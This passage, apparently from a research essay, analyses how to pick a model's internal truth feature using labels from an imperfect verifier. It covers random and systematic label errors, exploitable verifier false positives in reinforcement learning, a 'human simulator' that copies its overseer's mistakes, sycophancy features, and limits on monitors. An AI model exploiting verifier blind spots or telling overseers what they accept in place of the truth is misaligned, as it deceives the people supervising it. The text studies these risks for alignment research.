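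Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving in the limit where each observation carries very little information, which is roughly the situation at η = 0.45. If the two possible errors have the same maximum allowed probability, the average saving is 51% when that maximum is 5%, 58% when it is 1% and 64% when it is 0.1%. The average saving in this case is always between 36% and 75%, but the upper end is out of reach in practice, since even a 70% saving requires an error probability of about 2 in 10 million. If the allowed probabilities are very unequal, the saving can almost vanish.

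The test needs a value for η, and guessing too low leads to more wrong choices than expected. Someone who assumes 20% and stops at a lead of three will choose wrongly 23% of the time if the true rate is 40%. Guessing too high only wastes labels. The test is also optimal only if one of the two assumed situations is the real one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the average number of observations can exceed that of a fixed-size test when the truth lies in between. For example, if f and g are each right on half of their disagreement set, a lead of three takes nine labels on average, compared with seven for the fixed-size test. In that case, though, either choice is equally accurate on that set.

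### Labelling the same item again

At a flip rate of η = 30%, 21 single labels on the disagreement set pick the wrong candidate 2.6% of the time. Running the verifier three times on each item and taking the majority verdict lowers the flip rate to 3η² − 2η³, or 21.6%, if the runs err independently. But 21 labels then give only seven verdicts, which pick the wrong candidate 4.3% of the time.

Dorner and Hardt proved that, in general, one label on each of many items identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than majority votes on fewer items, provided the budget is large enough. They conjecture that this also holds for small budgets, and a search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found no counterexample. Hoeffding's inequality shows roughly why. A majority of three multiplies the average score by 1 + 2η(1 − η), which is at most 1.5, while tripling the number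 of items has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the average score by √3, about 1.73.

Part of the loss occurs because voting treats a 2–1 verdict the same as a 3–0 verdict. If the truth feature makes no errors and the verifier's runs are independent, a second label on the same item is exactly as useful as a label on a new one, as long as we count both separately. New items are more useful when the better candidate is sometimes wrong, because repeated labels on an item it gets wrong all count against it, while it will probably be right on a new item.

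Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. Relabelling can help if new items are hard to obtain, which is a real possibility here because two very similar candidates may disagree on only a handful of items in the pool. It can also help if label errors favour the worse classifier, because a majority vote may bring the error rates of the two closer together. Relabelling is useless when the verifier always gives the same item the same label, as a proof checker or a deterministic test suite does.

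The advice is different for fitting a new classifier. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits with artificial label errors, and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the error rate rose. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labelling many examples once is better for training when worker quality exceeds a threshold.

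### Unequal error rates

Random errors can make the agreement score misleading if the verifier mislabels true and false items at different rates. For example, a verifier might label 500 true items and 500 false ones, accepting every true item but also accepting each false item with probability 60%. The rival accepts all the true items and 100 of the false ones. The table gives the expected numbers.

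| Items | Number | Verifier accepts | Truth feature agrees | Rival agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| False, and the rival says false | 400 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| False, but the rival says true | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 720 |

The rival feature matches 720 of the verifier's labels and the feature that tracks truth matches 700, so the rival is chosen. The verifier's errors are random in the sense defined earlier, because nothing about the false items predicts which ones it will accept. But the 100 items on which the features disagree are all false, and the verifier gets most false items wrong. Collecting more labels therefore makes choosing the rival more likely.

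Write α for the false positive rate and β for the false negative rate. If a rival wrongly accepts a items and wrongly rejects b, the truth feature's expected lead is

a(1 − 2α) + b(1 − 2β)

items. It can only be negative if α or β exceeds one half. A false positive rate that high may sound far-fetched, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite measurements of 35% to 66.8% for judging models on answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

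When neither candidate is perfect, lower error rates can also lead to choosing the worse one. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of false items (α = 40%) and rejects no true ones (β = 0). One candidate wrongly rejects 60 true items, and the other wrongly accepts 100 false ones. The verifier contradicts the first candidate on all 60 of its mistakes, so that candidate agrees with the verifier on 60 fewer items than the truth feature does. The verifier shares 40 of the second candidate's 100 mistakes on average and contradicts the other 60, so that candidate agrees on only 20 fewer items than the truth feature. The second candidate is therefore chosen despite making 40 more mistakes. Dorner and Hardt's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is right.

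A different score solves the problem. For each candidate, take the share of items the verifier accepts among those the candidate calls true, and subtract the share it accepts among those the candidate calls false:

S = P(accept | candidate says true) − P(accept | candidate says false).

In the example with 1,000 items, the truth feature scores 500/500 − 300/500 = 0.40. The rival scores 560/600 − 240/400 = 0.33, so the truth feature again ranks above it.

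To see why, let π₁ be the share of items that are really true among those the candidate calls true, and π₀ the share among those it calls false. The verifier accepts true items at the rate 1 − β and false ones at the rate α, so it accepts a share α + (1 − α − β)π₁ of the first group and α + (1 − α − β)π₀ of the second. Subtracting gives

S = (1 − α − β)(π₁ − π₀).

The factor 1 − α − β is *Youden's J*. In the analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) in *Rate or Fate?*, the sign of J determines whether reinforcement learning with such a verifier succeeds. They credit J to a 1950 paper by Youden. In the example, J is 1 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.4. The truth feature has π₁ = 1 and π₀ = 0, so its expected score is J, and no other candidate can reach that score as long as J is positive. When the two error rates both equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor from the symmetric case.

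The statistical literature mostly reverses the comparison, subtracting the share of rejected items that the candidate calls true from the share of accepted items that it calls true. The difference is 0.625 for the truth feature and 0.50 for the rival. Random label errors multiply this difference by the same constant for every candidate, so they preserve the order of the candidates' *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on true items and on false ones. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), Menon and colleagues first showed in 2015 that minimising balanced error on corrupted labels leads to the same classifier as minimising it on clean ones. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) notes that the ordinary count of misclassifications loses this robustness when the flip rate depends on the label.

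Balanced accuracy can rank imperfect candidates differently from plain accuracy even when every label is right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the other responses. Judge B catches 57% and correctly passes 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because violations are rare. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule, and the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. Someone who cares most about the total number of mistakes might prefer judge B.

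Both corrected scores use labels on items where the two candidates agree, which cancel out of the agreement score. If one candidate is the truth feature, both are correct on these items, so the labels show how often the verifier accepts true and false statements. In the example, it accepts all 500 items that both candidates call true and about 60% of the 400 that both call false. It also accepts about 60% of the 100 disputed items, which indicates that they are false. Since this verifier never rejects a true statement, a single rejection of a disputed item rules out the candidate that called it true. Six labels on disputed items have a 95% chance of including a rejection.

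## When the verifier's errors match a candidate

No candidate can predict a verifier's random errors, but one that predicts its systematic errors will agree with the verifier on items where the truth feature does not. For example, suppose the verifier that accepts any answer within 1% of the correct one labels 1,000 sums. The truth feature classifies every sum correctly, and the acceptance feature accepts any answer within 1.5%.

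| Proposed answer | Sums | Verifier | Truth feature | Acceptance feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Wrong by less than 1% | 20 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Wrong by 1% to 1.5% | 10 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Wrong by more than 1.5% | 470 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The truth feature agrees with the verifier on 980 sums. The acceptance feature agrees with it on 990, even though it is wrong on 30. The two features disagree only on those 30 near misses, and the verifier gets 20 of them wrong.

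In general, let s be the share of items on which the acceptance feature and the verifier are wrong together, and let r be the share on which the acceptance feature is wrong and the verifier is right. If the truth feature makes no errors, the disagreement set makes up r + s of the pool and the expected gap in agreement scores is

A_truth − A_acceptance = r − s.

The truth feature is selected in the long run only if r exceeds s, meaning the verifier is right on more than half of the disagreement set. The verifier's accuracy on other items makes no difference.

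In the example, r is 1% and s is 2%. The truth feature wins about 9% of the time with 15 labels from the disagreement set, and only 0.7% of the time with 51. A verifier that is 70% accurate because it flips 30% of its labels at random can be a better guide here than one that is 98% accurate, since 38 of its labels from that set are enough for the truth feature to win at least 95% of the time.

The refinements that worked for random errors don't help here. Suppose we run Wald's sequential test on the near misses, assuming a random error rate of 20% and stopping at a lead of three. The test picks the acceptance feature 89% of the time, after seven labels on average, and gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of whichever feature it picks. The score S, which corrected for unequal error rates, also wrongly ranks the acceptance feature above the truth feature. The verifier accepts all 500 sums that the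 truth feature classifies as true and 20 of the 500 that it classifies as false, so the truth feature scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The acceptance feature scores 520/530 − 0/470 = 0.98.

The verifier's overall error rate, e, limits how inaccurate the winner can be on the pool. Since s cannot exceed e, any rival that is wrong on more than 2e of the pool has r > s and loses in the long run. A verifier with a 2% error rate can therefore favour only rivals that are wrong on less than 4% of the pool. This is reassuring if the pool resembles the questions that matter. If the pool is easier, a feature that is wrong on 3% of it could be wrong far more often on those questions.

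### Which errors can change the order

Toner and Storkey (2024) proved in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that only one kind of label error keeps the best candidate in first place for every list of candidates and every dataset. Such errors are symmetric, are equally likely on every item, and leave the correct label the most probable one.

They also proved that a weaker condition is enough when the list contains the best possible classifier, as ours does while the truth feature makes no errors. That classifier stays in first place as long as no item is more likely to get a wrong label than a right one. For example, a verifier that accepts each near miss with probability 40% has a systematic error, but in the long run it cannot put any rival ahead of the truth feature. A deterministic verifier fails this condition if it makes any mistake, because it repeats that mistake every time.

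Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, analyzed how such items limit the accuracy of a classifier learned from the labels. They measure how much a noisy label reveals about each item with a quantity called relative signal strength. When the true label is certain, this equals 1 − 2e(x), where e(x) is the chance that the verifier mislabels item x, or zero if e(x) exceeds one half. If the signal may be zero on a share ε of the items and there are two possible labels, no learning rule can guarantee an average error below ε/2, however many labels it gets. Reaching ε/2 involves guessing at random on the zero-signal items, which requires knowing which ones they are.

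If 2% of the items are such items, no learner can guarantee an error below 1%. That limit applies to the worst case over everything a learner might have to learn, and the error with a short list of candidates can be lower or higher. The error is zero if no candidate on the list shares the verifier's mistakes, because the truth feature is then selected, but it rises to 3% if the list includes the acceptance feature from the example, which is selected instead.

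### Adding random errors

A verifier can make both kinds of error. Suppose it first produces a label with the systematic pattern described by r and s, and then flips the label with probability η. Score the labels from the disagreement set +1 or −1 as before. Without the flips the average score is (r − s)/(r + s), and the flips multiply it by 1 − 2η. Putting the result into Hoeffding's inequality gives

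n = 2 ln(1/δ) × ((r + s) / ((1 − 2η)(r − s)))²

labels from the disagreement set, provided r exceeds s. The table uses η = 20% and δ = 5%, and the disagreement set is always 4% of the pool. The verifier makes no other systematic errors.

| s | r | Wrong labels in the whole pool | Wrong labels in the disagreement set | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 17 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 30 |
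| 1% | 3% | 20.6% | 35.0% | 67 |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | 20.9% | 42.5% | 267 |
| 1.9% | 2.1% | 21.1% | 48.5% | 6,658 |
| 2% | 2% | 21.2% | 50.0% | no number is enough |
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 57.5% | more labels favour the wrong feature |

As more of the verifier's errors become systematic, the right feature first becomes harder to identify, and then the wrong one is chosen. The verifier's overall error rate is nearly the same in every row of the table, so even a very precise measurement of it would not show which row applies.

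Random errors can't undo the reversal. In the example with r = 1% and s = 2%, a flip rate of 20% raises the truth feature's chance of winning with 15 labels from 9% to 21%, but only because the flips make the outcome closer to a coin toss.

In reinforcement learning, a systematic verifier error does harm when the model learns to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, calls a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. When the verifier is used to choose a feature, the error does harm if a candidate feature already predicts it, without the model having to learn to trigger it.

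### A feature that copies the verifier

In the limiting case, the acceptance feature gives the verifier's verdict on every item. Its tolerance in the example would then be 1%, the same as the verifier's. In this case r is zero, and the disagreement set consists only of the verifier's errors. Every label from that set matches the acceptance feature, so a single targeted label is certain to pick the wrong feature.

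Labelling items at random takes longer to reach the same result. The copy always matches the verifier, so the two features stay tied until the sample includes a verifier error. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that 100 random labels include at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 labels it is 95%. Labelling only the items where the candidates disagree, which saved the most labels when the verifier was reliable, selects the wrong feature fastest here.

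Christiano and colleagues made a similar calculation for training a reporter, where the copy is the human simulator. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, training can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000, because the data will probably contain no errors. The chance of at least one error is again 63% at an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and about 10% at 1 in 100,000. For a billion examples, they put the required rate at around one in a billion.

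Choosing between finished candidates needs far fewer labels than training does, so it can tolerate a much higher error rate. With 20 random labels and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one label is wrong is about 2%. But if the labels contain no errors, they fit the truth feature and the copy equally well, and choosing between the two requires something other than labels.

A perfect agreement score can be a warning sign. Suppose we know from another source that the verifier is wrong about 1% of items. A feature that tracks the truth without error should then disagree with the verifier on about three of 300 randomly chosen items, and it has only a 5% chance of agreeing on all of them. The simplest rule would still pick a candidate that scored 300 out of 300, although here that score is evidence against it.

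### Why more labels from the same verifier don't help

The example with 1,000 sums has two explanations. Either the truth feature tracks truth and the verifier is too lenient, or the acceptance feature tracks truth and the verifier is slightly too strict. We will call the features f and g to avoid giving away the answer.

| Items | Share | f | g | Verifier | If f tracks truth, the label is | If g tracks truth, the label is |
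|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and g agree | 97% | same as g | same as f | same as both | right | right |
| Verifier agrees with g | 2% | false | true | accepts | a false positive | right |
| Verifier agrees with f | 1% | false | true | rejects | right | a false negative |
| Verifier's error rate | | | | | 2% | 1% |

Both explanations predict every label in the table. The agreement score is higher for g because the verifier makes fewer errors under g's explanation, and none if g copies the verifier exactly. Using the score therefore amounts to assuming that the verifier errs as rarely as possible.

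The argument that more labels cannot settle the matter has four premises:

1. The verdicts of f and g are the same under both explanations. They depend only on the model's activations and on how the candidates read them.
2. The verifier's labels are also the same under both. The verifier applies some procedure to each item, and the outcome depends on the procedure and the item.
3. The choice uses only the items, the verdicts and this verifier's labels.
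4. Nothing known in advance about the verifier or the candidates favours either explanation.

Any deterministic rule for choosing then has the same input whichever explanation is correct, so it makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A rule that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time under one of the explanations. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same labels.

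The argument concerns what the person choosing can rule out. The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 does not equal 79.6 under any explanation, and anyone who can work it out has a second source of labels, so premise 3 no longer holds. Premise 3 does hold for a claim that only the verifier can check.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved results of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on a verifier's verdicts. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so only accepted responses can be misjudged. They compare the case where all accepted responses are correct with a case where some are wrong. The training record has the same probability distribution in both cases, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. Any monitor that relies only on this record is therefore equally likely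 to raise an alarm in either case.

Knowing that some responses are wrong is not enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues show that for every monitor and every accepted response, there is a possible assignment of correct and incorrect responses, containing some errors, under which the monitor misjudges that response with probability at least one half. No automatic correction based on the record can be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses, because an adjustment that helps under one assignment does harm if the correct and incorrect responses are swapped.

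The training record in this result includes the model's parameters and everything computed from them. Looking inside the model therefore helps only when combined with an assumption that connects the model's internals to the truth. The search for candidate features assumes that one of the candidates on the list tracks truth. This greatly narrows the possible ways of dividing the items into true and false, but it doesn't identify the right candidate.

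### What would break the tie

Further knowledge about the verifier can undermine premise 4. For instance, a verifier that compares an answer with the correct one and allows a tolerance never rejects a correct answer. In the table, 1% of the items are rejected by the verifier but marked as true by g. If g tracked truth, these would be false negatives, which this verifier cannot produce. A single such rejection therefore rules g out, and 15 labels from the disagreement set have a 99.8% chance of including one. With the same 15 labels, the agreement score picks the wrong feature about 91% of the time, because it does not use this fact about the verifier.

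This stops working when g is an exact copy of the verifier, because the verifier then never rejects an item that g classifies as true. Moya and colleagues assume that there are no false negatives, which leaves the accepted errors undetectable for the same reason.

We can also choose between the explanations by assuming a form for the errors, but the answer may then depend heavily on that assumption. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) makes this point about statistical models in which the error rate depends on both the true label and other properties of the item. If a verifier accepts 30% of some kind of item, perhaps 30% of those items are true and it makes no mistakes, or perhaps none are true and its false positive rate for them is 30%. A model that allows only certain mathematical forms for the error rate will give one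 answer, but a slightly different form can give a very different one.

A better verifier of the same sort reduces s, but may leave the same problem on fewer items. The Alignment Research Center considered training a reporter on the judgments of the first N in a series of increasingly careful human evaluators. This might produce a reporter that answers truthfully, or one that simulates an even more careful evaluator who can still be fooled. Requiring several reporters to agree does not help if training favours the same human simulator each time. A different kind of evidence can distinguish the truthful reporter from the simulator, such as an audit of selected labels by a method that does not share the verifier's mistakes.

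### The model may contain no acceptance feature

The identification argument depends on one of the candidates sharing the verifier's mistakes. If none does, systematic errors do little harm. For example, a feature for whether an answer contains a decimal point might be wrong about half of the 1,000 sums, so the disagreement set between it and the truth feature has 500 sums. The verifier is wrong about only 20 sums in total, so it agrees with the truth feature on at least 480 of those 500, and the truth feature is chosen by a wide margin.

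A model trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to track what the verifier accepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model could also learn to track what human labellers accept, because a prediction model already needs a good model of human behaviour and a component that answers questions could reuse it. In either case, the feature may not lie along one direction in the activations, and a particular search may not find it. Whether a model tracks acceptance may also depend on the verifier. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about what people believe, but may include very few verdicts from a new test suite.

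Search methods can select a feature other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added misleading features to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a feature for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A feature for punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and one for grammatical tense by less than 2. The paper suggests that sycophancy lowered accuracy most because it is more salient to the model. Sycophancy is closer to a verifier's acceptance than punctuation is, though the two are not the same.

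### The errors may be too irregular to track

Real verifiers fail in many unrelated ways. A test suite misses one bug because nobody tested empty inputs and another because of a rounding problem. A single direction in a model's activations seems unlikely to match all of these failures. Egashira and colleagues found some support for this view in reinforcement learning. A systematic false positive only delayed training, much as random errors do, when the model essentially could not exploit it.

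The acceptance feature can win even if it reproduces only some of the verifier's errors. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 5% of items, and the acceptance feature reproduces a tenth of those errors and makes its own on another 0.3% of items. Then s is 0.5% and r is 0.3%. Because s is larger than r, the acceptance feature wins in the long run. The verifier's remaining errors, on 4.5% of items, count against both features equally, so they cancel out.

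The acceptance feature is chosen over the feature that tracks truth if the verifier is also wrong on more than half of the items where the acceptance feature departs from the truth. This can happen even if the acceptance feature misses most of the verifier's errors. A feature that matches one common type of mistake, such as accepting near misses, could therefore be chosen even if the verifier's other errors follow no pattern. It would also need to be almost always right on everything else, which is probably the harder requirement. If the verifier is wrong on only 0.1% of items, a feature that is wrong on more than 0.2% can't be chosen over the one that tracks truth.

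### Truth may be the simpler feature

Perhaps we should favour the truth feature from the start because it is simpler. If a model stores truth along a single direction, answering honestly only requires reading that direction, while predicting a verifier's verdict may require working out the truth and then adding the verifier's mistakes. In 2022, Christiano made a similar point about Burns's proposal, saying that the main empirical question was whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss". Christiano thought it more likely than not that it is, at least for some time after models pass human level, but doubted that models would represent things humans don't understand in such a simple form.

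Others expect the two to be about equally simple. Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, considers a chatbot that is trained on human feedback and has a component that learns to predict the reward. The rule "say what the user believes is true" is about as simple as honesty and predicts the reward better, so Skade argues that the component may learn it instead.

Imitating human judgments can even be simpler than reporting the truth. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In their example, people live in this world, see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. To report truthfully whether an object is present, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, which takes more space for larger objects. The human simulator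 needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these rules grow more slowly than the patterns.

A few verifier errors can also outweigh the truth feature's advantage in prior probability. Suppose each additional bit in a candidate's description halves its prior probability, and the truth feature's description is 10 bits shorter than that of an exact copy of the verifier. The odds in favour of the truth feature then start at about 1,000 to 1. If we treat the verifier's errors as random with a rate of 1%, each label that matches only the copy divides these odds by 99. One such label reduces them to about 10 to 1, and a second makes them about 10 to 1 against. If the verifier's error rate really is 1%, 300 randomly chosen labels have an 80% chance of including at least two errors.

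The odds fall only because the calculation assumes that the errors are random. Someone might instead think that, if the truth feature is the right one, the verifier makes exactly the copy's mistakes. They should then expect the same labels whichever feature is right, and should leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. The choice would depend entirely on the preference for simplicity. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic that, when one of two models is favoured in advance and only a very small part of the training data favours the other, researchers could find ways to select the favoured one.

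Simplicity is also less useful for choosing from a finished list of candidates than it is during training. If the search returned both features as directions in the same layer, each is a weighted sum of the same activations, and neither is obviously simpler to read. Any difference in simplicity lies in the computation that produced those activations, which is much harder to measure.

### When the truth feature also makes mistakes

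A model's belief can be wrong, so the best available candidate may be only a better approximation to the truth than its rivals. Call it f again and its rival g. Let s_g be the share of items on which g and the verifier are wrong and f is right, and let s_f be the share on which f and the verifier are wrong and g is right. Then

A_f − A_g = (accuracy of f − accuracy of g) − 2(s_g − s_f).

The factor of 2 appears because an item that f gets right but g and the verifier get wrong adds to f's lead in accuracy but to g's lead in agreement with the verifier. Items on which both candidates are wrong cancel out. If f makes no errors, s_f is zero, the difference in accuracy is r + s, and the formula reduces to r − s. Random flips multiply the whole right-hand side by 1 − 2η, as before.

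For example, suppose f is 95% accurate and g is 93% accurate, and the verifier shares g's mistakes on 1.5% of items and f's on 0.3%. Then f's expected lead in agreement with the verifier is 2 − 2(1.5 − 0.3) = −0.4 percentage points, so the less accurate feature is expected to score higher. If the verifier instead shared each feature's mistakes on 1% of items, f would keep its full lead of 2 points.

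A theorem by Toner and Storkey corresponds to this condition. It covers verifier errors that are symmetric but more common on some items than others. If no candidate's mistakes are correlated with these errors, the candidate that agrees best with the labels is also the most accurate. If they are correlated, the strength of the correlation limits how much accuracy can be lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

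Toner and Storkey's experiments show that how well noisy labels work for selection depends heavily on the candidates. They mislabelled 42% of a dataset, always replacing one class with a particular other class, and used the noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen tree was 18% less accurate than the best one. On the same data, noisy labels worked well for deciding when to stop training a neural network. Across their datasets and training methods, stopping based on noisy labels did about as well as using clean ones in 93% of cases. Their theory did not predict this, and they call the theory incomplete.

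The formula also shows that a candidate's agreement score rises when it makes the same mistakes as the verifier. Suppose f and g are both 95% accurate, but f is never wrong on the same items as the verifier, while g and the verifier are both wrong on 2% of items. Then g's agreement score is 4 points higher, even though f is more useful for finding the verifier's mistakes.

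## What experiments show about random and systematic label errors

No published study appears to vary a verifier's errors while choosing among truth features inside a model. In some of the closest experiments, researchers choose among features using labels that contain no errors. In others, they compare random and systematic errors but use the labels to train a model, which can learn new behaviour and is not limited to a fixed list of existing features.

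### Labels from an easier task

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* comes closest to choosing from a list. The candidates are 128 or 256 directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model. They are either random directions or principal components, the directions along which the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair varies most. The labels come from a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. A direction's AUROC on these number statements sets its weight, which is proportional to

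exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

The verdict is then the weighted sum of all the directions' scores. A direction that sorts the number statements perfectly gets about 148 times the weight of one that performs at chance. But if one direction out of 256 were perfect and the other 255 were at chance, the perfect one would get only 37% of the total weight, so the method combines directions more than it selects one.

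One of the harder tasks uses school mathematics problems with two proposed solutions, one of them correct, and the model has to judge which one that is. The experimenters then plant a rival feature. For sycophancy, the prompt mentions a professor's answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. A probe that detects agreement with the professor is therefore right half the time, and it disagrees with the truth feature on half of the items. A few correct labels from this task would expose it. The number statements can't do so directly, because no professor appears in them. This is the planted feature that cost most methods more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. (Besides the weighted ensembles, the methods included CCS and several ways of prompting the model.)

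In two other datasets, the rival features occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking site, with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the verdicts of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than correctness. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's verdicts matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that the ensemble of principal components avoided the rival feature on LIAR but not on Civil Comments.

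The easy labels may have contributed little to the success on LIAR. Ensembles that use no labels also seem to succeed there. They weight each direction +1 or −1 depending on whether it agrees with the rest of the ensemble on more than half of the items. Combining several principal components may have mattered more than how the method weighted them.

These experiments don't test a faulty verifier, because the labels on the number statements are all correct. But a direction that ranks first on number comparisons may rank lower on political statements, and collecting more number labels would only give a more precise measure of performance on the wrong task. How well a probe trained on correct labels transfers to another task also depends on the model. A probe fitted to the number statements distinguished safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter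 Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version. CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model when half of its training examples were malicious.

### Models trained to make one kind of mistake

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built wrong features into models. They fine-tuned eight openly released language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, and to make systematic errors by following a fixed wrong rule when the name Bob appears. On addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On questions about who wrote a book, Bob accepts anyone with the right first name.

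On Alice's prompts the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe fitted there could track either. When Mallen and colleagues applied such probes to Bob's prompts, those in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's false answer. Nobody could have told these probes apart by collecting more of Alice's labels, so Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer whose margin over chance on Alice's prompts is at least 95% of the best layer's.

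Their hardest test combines this problem with the shift from easy questions to hard ones. They fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was a probe fitted to Bob's labels, which scored an average AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling was a probe fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87. The best method, an ordinary labelled probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 and so recovered 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it also trained on the rest of the questions, including Bob's. Unlabelled items that the model answers falsely can therefore harm the search for candidates as well as the choice between them.

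Mallen and colleagues also fitted probes to Bob's labels on Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes did not follow the model's output either, which suggests that the activations encode Bob's rule even when the model is answering as Alice. This is some of the best evidence that a feature for one labeller's mistakes can exist alongside a truth feature. But these models were trained on Bob's answers, and even then they did not learn some of his errors well. For example, fine-tuning did not teach them much of Bob's rule for state and provincial capitals, which is to accept the largest city in the region as its capital.

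### A direction for what people once believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied errors that a model has presumably picked up from ordinary text. For each of 15 personas, such as Charles Darwin, they collected false statements that the persona's contemporaries believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They matched these with false statements on the same topics that those contemporaries would have rejected. They trained one probe to separate these two groups and another to separate true statements from false ones. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.003).

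The small cosine is not very surprising. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and all the statements given to the era probe were false, so it could not use truth to separate them. The result does show that "people of that time believed this" can be read along a separate direction, and that the truth probe does not simply measure what the persona would say.

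On its own, a direction like this would be a weak alternative to the truth feature, because it mainly separates falsehoods from other falsehoods, but a mixture of the two could be much stronger. Suppose the truth direction gives 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the era direction gives 1 for statements people once believed and 0 for the rest. If we add the two scores and accept any statement above one half, we accept everything that is true and everything people once believed. The mixture is still a weighted sum of the activations, so a search for single directions could return it. If a verifier's only mistakes are to accept old misconceptions, the mixture matches its judgments exactly.

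The truth probe also scored the misconceptions as truer than the average false statement. Sturgeon and colleagues set its scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to play a persona, falsehoods from the persona's era scored 0.43, and the fine-tuning accounted for only about 0.05 of that. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly track how plausible or likely a statement is. If so, the best available truth feature already shares some mistakes with human labellers.

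Other kinds of fine-tuning changed the truth feature itself. Training on bad medical advice made the same model broadly misaligned, and the truth direction fitted afterwards had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the one fitted before. A truth feature may therefore have to be chosen again after further training.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

The clearest comparison of error types is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained large models on labels from small ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that the large "student" would use what it had already learned to do better than its weak supervisor, but it might instead copy the supervisor's mistakes. In an appendix, they examined what makes copying likely.

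In one test, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a model from the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. The weak supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k of the d numbers in each activation vector. The student probe could use all d, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly by giving the other numbers zero weight. The researchers fitted the supervisor on 10,000 correctly labelled examples, had it label 13,000 more, and fitted the student to those labels. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. On the test questions, it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the supervisor's errors.

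They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of these at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was without the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected from the formula for choosing between two candidates.

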